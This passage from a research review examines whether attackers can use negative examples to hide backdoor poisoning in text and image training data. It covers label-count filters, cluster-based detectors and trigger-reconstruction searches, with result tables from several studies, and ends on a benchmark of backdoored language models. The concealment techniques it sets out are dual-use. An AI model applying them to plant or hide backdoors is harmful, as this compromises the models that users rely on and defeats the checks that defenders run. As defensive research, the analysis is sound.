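Yang and colleagues added more negative examples. To make the poisoned examples, they inserted all three trigger words into a 10% sample of the examples outside the target class. To make the negative ones, they inserted each of the three possible pairs of trigger words into 10% of the examples in every class. They reported no z-scores, so the figures that follow are calculated from their ratios rather than measured.

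With two classes of equal size, there are six negative examples for every poisoned one, because each of the three pairs of trigger words is added to both classes. Each trigger word belongs to two of the pairs, so it appears in four negative examples for every poisoned one. Two of those four have the target label, as does the poisoned example, so three of the five examples containing the word have that label. This lowers p̂ from 100% to 60% and the z-score to about 45% of its value without negative examples.

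The IMDB training set in their paper has about 23,000 reviews. The table assumes that half of these are in the target class and ignores reviews in which the trigger words occur naturally.

| What the defender counts | Added examples containing it | Share with target label | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger word | 5,750 | 60% | 15 |
| Two trigger words in the same review | 3,450 | 67% | 20 |
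| All three trigger words in the same review | 1,150 | 100% | 34 |

Without negative examples, a single trigger word would also score 34. With them it scores 15, which is still far above DeBITE's threshold and the threshold of about 5 from Gardner and colleagues, but would probably stay below the much higher threshold that He and colleagues used. Whether the negative examples make a difference here therefore depends on the defender's threshold, which depends on how many ordinary words have similar scores. In a large set of film reviews, words of praise and complaint could well score above 15.

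The word's score also depends on the defender's choice of p0. A defender who receives only the poisoned dataset has to estimate p0 from it, and the poison raises that estimate. If the attacker added these 8,050 reviews to the 23,000 originals, about 52% of the combined dataset would have the target label, and the word's score would be about 12 instead of 15. The added reviews would also make up more than a quarter of the training data. Few data-only attackers could add that many unnoticed, although a smaller attack with the same six-to-one ratio would need fewer.

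Negative examples could even help the defender if DeBITE finds only one of the three trigger words and deletes it from every training text. The poisoned reviews would then contain the other two words, as a third of the negative examples already do. Of the unfavourable reviews with those two words, 1,150 would be labelled "positive" and 1,150 "negative", so the negative examples would weaken the link between the remaining words and the label "positive". This follows from the ratios, but Gupta and colleagues did not test DeBITE on a compound trigger.

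### What stays visible

The full combination of words keeps its perfect link to the target label however many partial triggers the attacker adds. In the case with 100 poisoned examples, its z-score stays at 10 while each word's score falls to 7 or 5. A defender who thought to count that combination would see the poison as clearly as if there were no negative examples.

Each trigger word also becomes more common. With the 2021 ratios, the attacker inserts it five times as often as the poisoned examples alone would require. Pairs of trigger words that rarely occur together in ordinary text would start to appear together regularly. To notice this, a defender needs to know how common the words normally are, perhaps from an older version of the dataset or from similar text elsewhere. Label counts alone don't provide this, and a sudden rise in a word's frequency may have an innocent cause, such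 as a wave of reviews of a new film.

Balanced labels around a word can also have an innocent cause. People who build datasets sometimes break the links between words and labels by changing a few words in existing texts, labelling the new versions and adding them to the data. Gardner and colleagues showed that, under strong assumptions, this removes the links if the edits change the label half the time. In a set of yes-or-no questions, where edits typically changed the label around 43% of the time, almost all words in the edited examples had label shares within the range expected by chance. In edited film reviews, where every edit changed the label, there was no clear improvement. An honest dataset builder and an attacker using negative examples can therefore have much the same effect on the counts, so balanced counts don't prove honest editing or an attack.

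### The cost of counting combinations

If the full combination of trigger words gives the attack away, a defender could count combinations instead of single words. He et al. tried a limited version of this with pairs of neighbouring words. It worked about as well as counting single words when the trigger was an inserted sentence, where the same words always appear side by side. When the trigger words were scattered, the attack still succeeded every time on both datasets they tested. Scattered words have different neighbours in each text, so no single pair occurs often enough to stand out. The words of the 2021 trigger were also at random positions, so a defender would have to count combinations of words from anywhere in the same text.

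A text with d different words contains d(d − 1)(d − 2)/6 possible sets of three words. The table applies this formula to average text lengths and training-set sizes from Yang and colleagues, as if no word were repeated within a text.

| Training set | Texts | Average words per text | Pairs per text | Triples per text | Triples to count in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 70,000 | 17 | 136 | 680 | 48 million |
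| Jigsaw | 144,000 | 70 | 2,415 | 54,740 | 7.9 billion |
| IMDB | 23,000 | 234 | 27,261 | 2.1 million | 48 billion |

An ordinary computer can easily count the word triples in short texts, including the datasets that Gupta and colleagues used, which average 10 to 20 words per text. IMDB's film reviews are much harder, requiring about a thousand times as many counts as Twitter from a third as many texts. The real figure is lower because reviews repeat words. If a typical review had 140 different words, it would contain about 450,000 triples instead of 2.1 million. But a defender doesn't know how many words the trigger has, and a single text with 234 different words would contain about 122 million groups of four.

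Attack designers have cited this growth as an advantage. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) describes an attack whose trigger combines several word pieces, and which trains the model to ignore each piece by itself, much as negative examples do. The paper argues that the computation needed to find such a trigger grows exponentially. That is a reasonable worry for a defender who has only the finished model and must try combinations from the whole vocabulary, since 28,000 words allow about 3.7 trillion triples. A defender with the training data needs to consider only the combinations that occur in it, and can skip any word that appears in too few examples to matter, because a combination can't be more common than its rarest word.

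Testing so many combinations also produces more chance findings, but this is a minor problem. Suppose a defender corrects for it by dividing a 1% significance level by 3.7 trillion, the number of possible triples. With balanced labels, a triple that always had the same label would still be significant if it appeared in 49 examples, because 49 matching labels are so unlikely to occur by chance. The 100 poisoned examples used above would be more than enough.

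Innocent word combinations are probably a bigger obstacle. Film reviews that contain "waste", "time" and "money" must be overwhelmingly negative, and there will be thousands of similar triples. Copied passages, advertisements and standard phrases could also be perfectly linked to a label. The defender would have to sort through these by hand or with some other test.

The search would take less computation if it first listed the words with somewhat raised z-scores and then counted combinations only among those. With the 2021 ratios, all three trigger words would be on the list. A list of 1,000 words would allow about 166 million triples, but most reviews would contain only a small fraction of the listed words. An attacker could keep the trigger words off the list by using partial triggers only in the other class, but this would cause the unwanted behaviour described above.

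### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published test of a label-count filter on text data that includes negative examples, although one may exist. The appendices to the 2023 paper by He and colleagues vary how common the trigger words are and which features the filter counts, but every inserted trigger comes with the target label. The follow-up, *SEEP*, adds an attack that replaces words with synonyms, again without negative examples. Two attack papers, one by Yang and colleagues and one by Zhang and colleagues, used negative examples but tested them against other kinds of defence.

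The dilution follows directly from the formula, but nobody seems to have measured whether it lets poisoned examples through a working filter when the number of negative examples is realistic and ordinary words also have high scores. The most useful experiment would keep the number of poisoned examples fixed and run the same filter with and without negative examples, at several thresholds.

Scoring a filter would also need some care. Negative examples are correctly labelled, so the usual definition of false rejection treats them as clean data. A filter that removed all 6,900 of them in the IMDB example would be counted as wrongly rejecting clean data, even though the attacker added them all. If it removed the negative examples but missed the poison, the backdoor would remain and might start activating by accident again.

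## Can negative examples hide poisoned data in a model's internal representations?

Poisoned examples usually form a separate cluster among a model's internal representations, and several well-known detectors look for it. The assumption that this cluster exists is called latent separability. In image classifiers, negative examples can make the cluster much harder to find, but this has worked only with a fairly small amount of poisoned data and usually makes the backdoor less reliable.

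### Why poisoned examples form a cluster

To classify a scathing film review as "positive", a network must give the trigger sentence more weight than the rest of the text. The network's internal vectors for poisoned reviews therefore all share a strong trigger component, which puts them close together and away from the vectors for genuine positive reviews.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found that training amplifies this difference. They used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, and triggers as small as a single pixel. Their method could not find the poison in the raw images but could find it in a trained network's representations. They measured how widely one class's vectors spread along their direction of greatest variation. This measure rose from 1,194 to 1,613 when they added planes with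 the trigger to the "bird" class, and from 1,017 to 1,884 when they added cars with the trigger to the "cat" class.

A backdoored model can classify an image almost entirely by its trigger. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) poisoned GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs with 43 classes, using images from one class that made up 0.5% of the data. The model then assigned the target label to 54.6% of triggered images across all classes. When the researchers pasted the trigger onto random images that belonged to no class, the model assigned the target label to 98.7% of them.

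*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) adds a second explanation. A backdoored model learns two nearly unrelated tasks, one based on the content of the image and the other on the trigger, so it need not represent examples from the two tasks in similar ways. Both explanations suggest that an attacker could weaken the cluster by ensuring that the trigger alone is not enough to predict the label.

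### Four detectors that depend on the cluster

Spectral Signatures, the method of Tran and colleagues, takes the vectors of all training examples with one label and subtracts their average. It finds the direction in which the vectors vary most and scores each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction. A distant group of poisoned examples stretches the data towards itself and so gets high scores. The defender removes the highest-scoring examples, one and a half times as many as the expected amount of poison, and retrains the model. Tran and colleagues prove that the highest scores will pick out the poison reliably if:

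‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

The two μ terms are the average vectors of the clean and poisoned examples, ε is the poisoned share of the examples with that label, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The formula requires the averages to be about 7.7σ apart with 10% poison and about 14σ apart with 3%. The method can also work with smaller gaps, but rare poison is harder to find because the required gap grows as ε shrinks. On CIFAR-10, with 250 or 500 poisoned images in the target class, the filter usually removed all or nearly all of them. In the worst of the main results, it missed 57 of 250, yet the retrained model assigned the target label to only 2.0% of triggered images, compared with 1.2% for an unpoisoned model.

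Activation Clustering comes from Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. It compresses the vectors from the network's last hidden layer to ten numbers each and splits every class into two clusters. Clean classes also get two clusters, so the defender has to check whether the split means anything. An unusually small cluster is suspicious, as is one that a model trained without it would assign to another class. The defender can also calculate the silhouette score, which averages the following quantity over all examples:

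(b − a) / max(a, b)

The silhouette score compares an example's average distance to the others in its own cluster with its average distance to those in the other cluster. A score near 1 means the two clusters are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. Chen and colleagues also tried the method on film reviews, where 10% of the "negative" class were favourable reviews containing a trigger. It identified every poisoned review without a false alarm. The silhouette score was 0.30 for the poisoned class and 0.07 for the same class without poison.

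Tang and colleagues' SCAn method compares each class with the others. It treats an image's vector as the sum of a class identity, such as whose face the image shows, and a variation, such as pose or lighting. It assumes that the variation follows the same distribution in every class and estimates that distribution from a small set of clean images. It then tests whether one identity or two would better explain the vectors in each class, since a class that contains poison should need two. In one test, clean images amounting to 0.3% of the dataset were enough, but a defender with no trusted data could not use the method as designed.

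SPECTRE, by Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), addresses a weakness in Spectral Signatures. Clean images of birds may vary more along some other direction than along the one that separates them from the poison, and Spectral Signatures then uses the wrong direction to find the poison. SPECTRE estimates the average and spread of the clean data with statistics that a few outliers can't distort much. It then rescales the vectors so that clean data vary about equally in every direction, which makes the poison stand out. In a test on CIFAR-10 with a one-pixel trigger, SPECTRE removed the backdoor at every amount of poison tested, while Spectral Signatures failed to produce a clean model with 64 to 256 poisoned images.

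### An early attempt with cover images

Tang and colleagues developed SCAn in response to their own attack, which used negative examples. The attack's backdoor was source-specific, meaning the trigger worked only on images from a chosen class. A face-recognition system with such a backdoor might mistake one administrator for the chief executive when he wears the trigger, but correctly recognise anyone else who wears it.

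The attack used poisoned images from the source class and negative examples called "cover images", which were correctly labelled images from other classes with the whole trigger added. The model had to learn that the trigger mattered only together with source-class content, so that content worked much like the part of a compound trigger that is missing from the negative examples.

Few cover images were necessary. In the traffic sign training data, 2% of the images were poisoned and 0.1% were cover images. The model assigned the target label to 97.0% of triggered images from the source class and 12.1% of those from other classes. With 1% cover images, the rate for other classes dropped to 4.7%.

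Activation Clustering performed much worse against this attack. To catch 95% of the poisoned classes in the traffic-sign data, it also had to flag 77.5% of the clean ones, compared with none for an ordinary backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the false alarm rate was 21.1%. SCAn had false alarm rates of 0.15% and 0% at the same detection level.

Tang and colleagues also plotted the vectors along the two directions of greatest variation, and the poisoned images were mixed in with the clean ones. The two groups could still be separable along other directions. In an example from Hayase and colleagues, poisoned images couldn't be distinguished from clean ones along the top two directions but were separate along others with less variation.

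Later tests by Qi and colleagues confirm that detectors could still find the poison despite the cover images. With 150 poisoned and 150 cover images in CIFAR-10, SCAn and SPECTRE each removed all of the poison. SCAn also discarded 4.9% of the clean data, while SPECTRE discarded only 0.2%. The detectors likely succeeded because source-class images with the trigger always had the target label, so the network could still learn a distinct feature for that combination.

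### Making the trigger an unreliable clue

Qi and colleagues removed this consistency. They added triggers to images from all classes, then gave a random subset of them the target label and left the rest correctly labelled. In a film-review dataset, for example, two scathing reviews could contain the same trigger sentence, with one labelled "positive" and the other "negative".

To fit both the poisoned and the negative examples, a network has to combine the trigger with details of the individual images, because relying only on the trigger would get the negative examples wrong and ignoring it would get the poisoned examples wrong. Qi and colleagues expected this to weaken the trigger component and mix it with image content, so that the vectors for poisoned images would be more like those of the clean images around them. They present this as an intuition. Their experiments measure how well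 detectors find the poison, which is only indirect evidence of what the network learned.

Unlike the partial triggers in the word-based attacks described earlier, these negative examples contradict the poisoned ones, which makes the backdoor less reliable.

To recover some of the lost success, the researchers used weakened, varied triggers in training and a stronger one in testing. In one version, the full trigger was a faint picture blended into the whole image, and each poisoned or negative training image contained only some pieces of it. At test time, the full trigger gave a stronger signal than any negative example had. The researchers also hoped that varying the pieces would keep the poisoned images' vectors from forming a tight cluster.

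### What happened on CIFAR-10

The main experiments used 150 poisoned images, about 0.3% of the training data. The attacker changed only the data, and the defender trained a network from scratch. All figures are averages of three runs. The table shows the results of the blended-picture attack as the number of negative examples rose. The last column gives the attack success rate after SPECTRE filtered the data and the defender retrained the model.

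| Negative examples | Attack success before filtering (%) | Poison removed by SPECTRE (%) | Attack success after filtering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0 | 67.3 | 9.1 |
| 50 | 86.5 | 45.3 | 29.2 |
| 100 | 83.9 | 37.1 | 37.9 |
| 150 | 76.5 | 6.9 | 69.0 |
| 200 | 74.1 | 0.0 | 78.2 |
| 300 | 65.6 | 0.0 | 57.9 |
| 450 | 56.5 | 0.0 | 62.8 |

With one negative example per poisoned one, SPECTRE missed almost all of the poison, and the backdoor survived retraining. Using more than 200 negative examples made the backdoor less reliable without hiding it any better from SPECTRE. In some rows of the table, attack success was higher after filtering than before, probably because of random variation between training runs. Other differences of a few points may also be noise.

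In these tests, SPECTRE removed 225 images from the single class that looked most suspicious. If it had chosen the right class and picked images from it at random, it would have removed about 4% of the poison. It removed none at any setting with 200 or more negative examples, which suggests that it often chose the wrong class. The negative examples may therefore have hidden which class was the target as well as which images in it were poisoned. A defender who already suspected a particular class might get better results than those in the table.

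The silhouette scores also indicate a weaker cluster. Qi and colleagues compared their attack with six others, which scored between 0.26 and 0.47, including 0.29 for the attack by Tang and colleagues. The blended attack with negative examples scored 0.11, and a second version, which used small patches as triggers, scored 0.09.

Chen and colleagues had suggested treating a class as suspicious if it scored above a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues scored the clusters their algorithm found, while Qi and colleagues scored the true groups of poisoned and clean images. A defender can't calculate Qi and colleagues' score without already knowing which images are poisoned.

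### How much of this was due to the negative examples?

The table's first row already includes the weakened, varied triggers, which make detection harder on their own. SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poison in that row but 96.4% in an ordinary blended attack with the full trigger. Combining results from several of the paper's experiments separates the effect of these triggers from that of the negative examples.

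| Trigger in training images | Negative examples | Attack success before filtering (%) | Poison removed by SPECTRE (%) | Attack success after filtering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | None | 89.0 | 96.4 | 5.7 |
| Full | Yes | 52.1 | 28.0 | 32.5 |
| Weakened and varied | None | 89.0 | 67.3 | 9.1 |
| Weakened and varied | Yes | 76.5 | 6.9 | 69.0 |

The share of poison removed fell by 68 percentage points when negative examples were added to the full trigger, and by 60 points when they were added to the weakened ones. Weakening the triggers without negative examples lowered it by 29 points, so most of the concealment came from the negative examples. They also cut attack success to 52.1% when the trigger was the same in training and testing, but weakened triggers brought it back up to 76.5%, so an attacker would want to use both.

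Two further comparisons in the paper changed only whether the data contained negative examples. One used varied patches as triggers, and the other used several separate pixels. The last four columns show the percentage of poison each detector removed.

| Trigger | Negative examples | Attack success before filtering (%) | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
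| Patches | 0 | 100.0 | 62.7 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 94.7 |
| Patches | 300 | 98.8 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pixels | 0 | 87.7 | 33.3 | 0.0 | 55.3 | 64.0 |
| Pixels | 150 | 73.8 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

These comparisons are the best evidence that negative examples can hide poisoned data from this family of detectors. The negative examples also reduced attack success, by 14 points for the pixels and about one point for the patches.

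Activation Clustering found no poison in any row of the results, so its failures can't be attributed to negative examples. The new attack defeated all four detectors, but two of them, Activation Clustering and SCAn, also missed all of the poison in the simpler, ordinary blended attack.

The number of added images doesn't explain the results either. The blended attack with negative examples added 300 images in total, so Qi and colleagues also ran the older attacks with 300 added images each. SPECTRE removed at least 98.7% of the poison in each of the older attacks.

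The tests gave the defender some advantages. Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE used the true amount of poison to set how many images to remove. Training with randomly flipped or shifted images can change how well a detector works, so the researchers trained models both with and without these changes and reported whichever result was better for the defender. Someone checking real data wouldn't know which result to trust.

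### Where the concealment breaks down

Larger amounts of poison are harder to hide, just as they are in word counts. Qi and colleagues varied the number of poisoned images from 50 to 1,000 and increased the negative examples in proportion. The detectors became much more effective as the number of poisoned images approached 1,000. The researchers attribute this to the trigger becoming so common that the network learns a strong signal for it despite the negative examples.

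Using too little poison can also weaken the attack. The blended version succeeded only 18.1% of the time with 50 poisoned images and 58.2% with 100. It stayed well hidden up to about 200 images, where SPECTRE still removed less than 30% of the poison, so the range in which it is both effective and well hidden is rather narrow. The patch version was more of a threat. With 50 poisoned images, it succeeded 75.1% of the time, and SPECTRE removed 6% of the poison.

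Even when the concealment succeeded, the poisoned and clean vectors still differed. The researchers used their knowledge of which examples were poisoned to find the flat boundary that best separated the two groups. In attacks with negative examples, the groups were much closer to this boundary than in ordinary attacks. Some information about the poison therefore remained in the vectors, but a defender who didn't know which examples were poisoned would need another way to extract it. According to Qi and colleagues, attackers who control the training process have made poisoned and clean examples indistinguishable, but it is unclear whether someone who controls only the data can do so.

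Detection also depends on which network the defender trains. The main experiments used a small ResNet image classifier. When the researchers repeated them on VGG-16, an older and larger design, Spectral Signatures removed 59.3% of the poison in the blended attack and 53.3% in the patch attack, while discarding about 4% of the clean data. SPECTRE, the strongest detector in the main tests, removed none. On a third network, MobileNet-V2, Spectral Signatures removed about 3% of the poison. An attacker who controls only the data may not know which network the defender will use, so training several networks and running more than one detector on each might reveal poison that a single check would miss.

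### Results on other image data

On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, SPECTRE removed all of the poison from ordinary blended and patch attacks, but none when the attacks included negative examples. Before filtering, the blended attack succeeded 93.1% of the time without negative examples and 60.8% with them. For the patch attack, the rates were 98.3% and 85.7%. These results agree with those on CIFAR-10 and suggest that negative examples can considerably reduce an attack's success.

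The traffic-sign results are harder to interpret. SPECTRE removed none of the poison from the attacks with negative examples, but it also removed none from three of the four older attacks, including the ordinary blended one. Negative examples again made the poison harder to find, but they did not hide it completely from Spectral Signatures. That defence removed 43.0% of the poison from the blended attack with negative examples, compared with 70.9% from the ordinary one, and 74.4% from the patch attack with negative examples, compared with all of it from an ordinary patch attack. In both patch attacks it also discarded about a quarter of the clean data.

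Poison can also evade these detectors for reasons that have nothing to do with negative examples:

- *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested Spectral Signatures on a different kind of attack, whose poisoned images lay close to the clean ones in the representations. The detector found no poison in most of the tests, although the researchers had told it which class to examine.
- *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that clustering can struggle with subtle triggers such as a single pixel.
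- *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) applied SPECTRE to yet another attack. It worked in some cases on a dataset of house numbers, but its accuracy never exceeded 50% on STL10, another image dataset, even though it had to search only the target class.

Researchers therefore need to also run the experiment without negative examples before they can attribute a detector's failure to them. Similarly, a defender who finds no separate cluster in real data can't conclude either that the data are clean or that an attacker added negative examples.

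### Would it work on text?

No one appears to have published a repeat of Qi and colleagues' experiment using text, either in the years immediately after it or in 2025 and 2026. Researchers still use the detectors outside image classification, though. For example, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies Spectral Signatures to models that process code, where the attacks it examined reached 100% success with as little as 1% of the data poisoned.

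The existing tests on text are poor baselines for measuring the effect of negative examples. Activation Clustering worked perfectly on film reviews in 2018, but the trigger in that test was an artificial word at the end of every poisoned review. The cluster filter that He and colleagues tested in 2023 missed all of the poison in offensive tweets even without negative examples, so adding them to that test can't show whether they help the attacker.

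The image results may also not carry over to compound word triggers. In the attacks by Yang and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, the full combination of trigger words always had the target label. This labelling is more like the source-specific attack of Tang and colleagues than the random labelling of Qi and colleagues. If SCAn and SPECTRE found the source-specific poison because it was labelled consistently, a compound word trigger might still produce a detectable cluster, even though each word looks less suspicious in the label counts.

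An attacker could instead copy the random labelling by putting the same words into both poisoned and negative examples. That might weaken the cluster, but the words would then predict the label less reliably, and the backdoor would probably work less often. Qi and colleagues recovered some of that loss with images by blending the trigger in faintly during training and more strongly at test time. Words can't be made fainter, although an attacker could use fewer of them in training than in testing. It is unclear whether a language model would respond to the extra words as the image classifiers responded to the stronger trigger.

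## Do negative examples hinder searches for the trigger in a finished model?

A defender who receives only a finished model can't count words or look for clusters in the training data, but can still search for the trigger. In image classifiers, negative examples seem to make the usual kind of search less reliable. There is much less evidence for language models, because the recent studies don't compare the same search on models trained with and without negative examples.

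### How trigger reconstruction works

Trigger reconstruction assumes that some small change to the input makes a backdoored model give one particular output, whatever else the input contains. For each class, the defender looks for a single change that moves all of a set of clean images into that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the rest, it is probably the attacker's target.

Zhu, Tang and colleagues, in *Gradient Shaping*, a study presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2024, describe the search as minimising this quantity over M and Δ:

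Σ loss( t, f( (1 − M)·x + M·Δ ) ) + λ · size(M, Δ)

Here f is the model, t is the class under test, and the sum runs over the clean images x. M is a mask that marks which pixels to change, and Δ is the pattern to put there. The first term is small when the model assigns the changed images to class t. The second term penalises large changes, with weight λ. Neural Cleanse, a detector from 2019, uses the size of the mask as the penalty.

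There are too many possible patterns to try them all, so the defender starts from a random one and calculates the gradient, which gives the slight change to each pixel that would reduce the total fastest. Many small changes of this kind may lead to a working trigger.

### Why near misses help the search

The gradient is useful only if a partly correct pattern already has some effect. Most backdoors meet this condition, for the same reason that partial triggers set them off by accident. The reconstruction method *UNICORN* (2023), for example, needed only ten clean images per class to recover a yellow patch in the same corner as the attacker's. The recovered patch was not identical to the original, but the model also reacted to similar patches.

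Zhu and colleagues measured this tolerance as the trigger's effective radius, the smallest change to the trigger's pixels that stops the backdoor from working, averaged over many images. They compared ten attacks on CIFAR-10, training ten clean and ten backdoored models for each. Neural Cleanse was generally better at detecting attacks with a larger radius, and the radius accounted for about 60% of the variation in its performance (r² = 0.60). Ten attacks are a small sample, and the attacks also differed in other ways.

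An attacker might therefore want a backdoor with a small radius. Gradient shaping aims for this by adding correctly labelled images that contain the trigger with random noise on it. These negative examples, like those with partial triggers, push the model to react only to the exact trigger, so its output has to change sharply over a short distance.

### What the theory proves

The theoretical argument has two steps. The first treats the search as a walk along a line with one valley that contains the trigger. A search that enters the valley stays there and finds the trigger. If q is the chance of starting outside the valley and p is the chance that a step from outside lands in it, then:

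probability of finding the trigger within n steps = 1 − q(1 − p)ⁿ

The formula printed in the paper contains an algebraic error that can make the probability negative, so the version above is rederived from the same argument. Suppose the valley covers 10% of the line and each step from outside has a 1% chance of landing in it. The search then succeeds within 100 steps about 67% of the time. If the valley covers only 1% of the line and the chance per step is 0.1%, the search succeeds within 100 steps about 10% of the time.

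The second step concerns the local Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest rate at which the model's output changes near a given input. Zhu and colleagues argue that a model that fits both the poisoned and the noised examples has a higher constant than a model trained without the noised ones, provided the noise stays below a certain limit. They infer that the valley around the trigger becomes narrower, so the search is less likely to find it.

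This makes the effect plausible but does not prove that a real detector will fail. An image has thousands of dimensions, and the researchers acknowledge they could not derive a direct relationship between the noise and the effective radius.

### How much detection fell

In the experiments, the attacker changed only the training data, and poisoned images made up 6% of it, about twenty times the share in the main experiments by Qi and colleagues. The defender had the finished model and 10% of the clean training data. The researchers added noised negative examples to seven existing attacks and ran four reconstruction-based detectors.

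The table shows AUC on CIFAR-10 for Neural Cleanse and for Pixel, the detector that performed best overall. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 50%. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse, original attack | Neural Cleanse, noised examples added | Pixel, original attack | Pixel, noised examples added |
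|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNet) | 79.9 | 54.7 | 91.8 | 80.2 |
| Patch with softened labels (LSBA) | 66.5 | 55.1 | 81.0 | 63.7 |
| Mixture of ordinary features (Composite) | 67.9 | 53.5 | 85.2 | 72.9 |
| Clean-label (Latent) | 79.2 | 52.5 | 87.9 | 76.0 |
| Faint pattern (DEFEAT) | 65.2 | 58.8 | 69.6 | 61.4 |
| Faint pattern (IMC) | 68.0 | 55.9 | 79.8 | 71.1 |
| Blended picture (Adaptive-Blend) | 67.1 | 54.2 | 76.9 | 62.8 |

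On average, Neural Cleanse's score fell from 70.5% to 55.0%, which is little better than guessing. Pixel's score fell from 81.7% to 69.7%, so its warnings were still useful. The other two detectors, TABOR and K-arm, each lost about 13 points. Results on two other image datasets were similar.

The negative examples in Adaptive-Blend, an attack by Qi and colleagues, hid its poison from cluster-based detectors. But Neural Cleanse did about as well against Adaptive-Blend as against several attacks without negative examples. Adding noised examples then lowered Neural Cleanse's AUC by another 13 points. How closely the negative examples resemble the trigger seems to matter, although the study did not test Adaptive-Blend without its original negative examples.

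Zhu and colleagues describe training two clean and two backdoored models for each combination of dataset and architecture. That would allow only a few possible AUC values, so it isn't clear how they arrived at figures as precise as 79.9%. The drop in AUC is consistent enough across attacks and detectors that it is probably real, but differences of a few points between rows may mean nothing.

The reconstructed patterns also became less useful. They overlapped with the real trigger by less than 20% when the training data included noised examples, compared with roughly 10% to 60% when it didn't. Many worked almost as well on clean models, so the search had probably found natural weaknesses instead of the planted trigger. A defender can try to remove a backdoor by training the model on correctly labelled images that contain the reconstructed pattern. With TABOR's reconstruction of the BadNet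 patch, this training changed attack success by 97.5 percentage points for the original attack, but by only 1.5 points when the attacker had added noised examples.

### When the effect is weak

A slower search did not solve the problem. Neural Cleanse still had an AUC of around 55% against the enhanced BadNet attack when it used steps a tenth of the usual minimum size. But the negative examples helped the attacker less in several other conditions.

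Negative examples hinder the search less when the trigger is already faint. K-arm's AUC fell by only 5 to 6 points for the two faint-pattern attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 25 for the ordinary patch. If the noised triggers in the negative examples differ too much from the real one, many close approximations still activate the backdoor, and detection improves. If they differ too little, the backdoor becomes more fragile than the model's ordinary classifications. A defender could then disable the trigger by adding a little noise to every input, without changing how the model classifies normal images.

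Zhu and colleagues also expect no benefit for backdoors in which the model barely prefers the target label. The output around such a trigger doesn't have to change steeply, so the added examples can't make the search much harder. They also found little difference with GangSweep, a removal method that reconstructs triggers without following gradients. After GangSweep was applied, Adaptive-Blend's success rates with and without the noised examples differed by at most four points on all three datasets.

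### Support and counter-evidence from other image studies

Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023) independently pursued the same idea in *BELT*. They call near misses that activate the backdoor "fuzzy triggers" and add correctly labelled images containing them to the training data. They report that this helped four older attacks evade seven defences while barely reducing attack success. However, their attacker supplied a finished model and could also change the loss function, which an attacker who only controls the data can't do. They also acknowledge that a backdoor can become so exact that minor changes to the trigger stop it from working.

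*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. The paper studies CLIP, a model that matches images with text, when a contractor adapts it for a customer by training a small added network. The detector reconstructs a faint pattern for each class and checks both how often the pattern works and how easily the search found it. It correctly classified 47 of 50 models, of which ten were clean and forty were backdoored.

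They then had the attacker train the model to ignore slightly altered versions of its trigger. Average attack success on the classes used in training fell from 99.0% to 64.1%. The detector's reconstructed triggers worked 69.8% of the time on its own test images, down from 95.3%. The researchers report that the detector flagged eight of the ten models. Their table might support only seven, because two reconstructed triggers worked on fewer than half of the images and a third model had a low anomaly score.

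Another attack in their tests, WaNet, slightly warps the whole image and always includes correctly labelled images with different warps. On one dataset, the reconstructed trigger worked 73% of the time against WaNet and 93% to 99% against the other three attacks. WaNet's 73% was still 51 points higher than the rate for any other class, so the target class still stood out.

Jindal and colleagues tried only one way of avoiding their detector, which is too little to support their conclusion that any such attempt would inevitably harm the attack. The enhanced attacks in the 2024 study generally still succeeded more than 95% of the time. The difference may come from the trigger. Jindal and colleagues used a very faint pattern spread over the whole image, and they suggest that the image's own pixels could disturb it once the model had learned to respond only to an exact match. Their detector was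 also built for faint patterns, whereas Neural Cleanse did no better than guessing in this setting, even without the adapted attack.

### Why words are harder to search for

A search can adjust a pixel's brightness in small steps, but in text it has to replace one whole word with another. The gradient can only indicate which replacements look promising, so the search must test them on the model, which may respond very differently than the gradient predicted.

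A compound trigger makes this worse, especially if negative examples have stopped its individual words from having any effect. Otherwise, the defender could find those words by testing the vocabulary one word at a time. When only the full combination has an effect, the defender has to search the trillions of possible combinations mentioned earlier, with no partial effects to show which guesses are close.

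Well-made negative examples come close to this second case. In the IMDB experiment by Yang and colleagues, the backdoored model assigned the target label to reviews with certain partial triggers only slightly more often than an unpoisoned model did. The gap was too small to distinguish from chance with a test on 150 reviews. A defender with access to the model's weights might still notice small changes in its confidence that don't appear in the final labels.

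The 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues is the closest to a direct test on text, but it varied both the negative examples and the wording of the poisoned text. Trigger searches also often fail even when the attacker makes no special effort to hinder them. In one competition on recovering triggers from language models, gradient-based searches found only about 16% of the triggers, roughly as much as randomly sampling sentences. As with the cluster detectors, a failed search alone is therefore little evidence that negative examples were the cause.

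### ToxScreen

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored language models, built from six base models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests, label them as safe, or write negatively about a topic or person. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. One of the researchers' criteria for a stealthy backdoor is specificity, meaning that only the trigger activates the behaviour.

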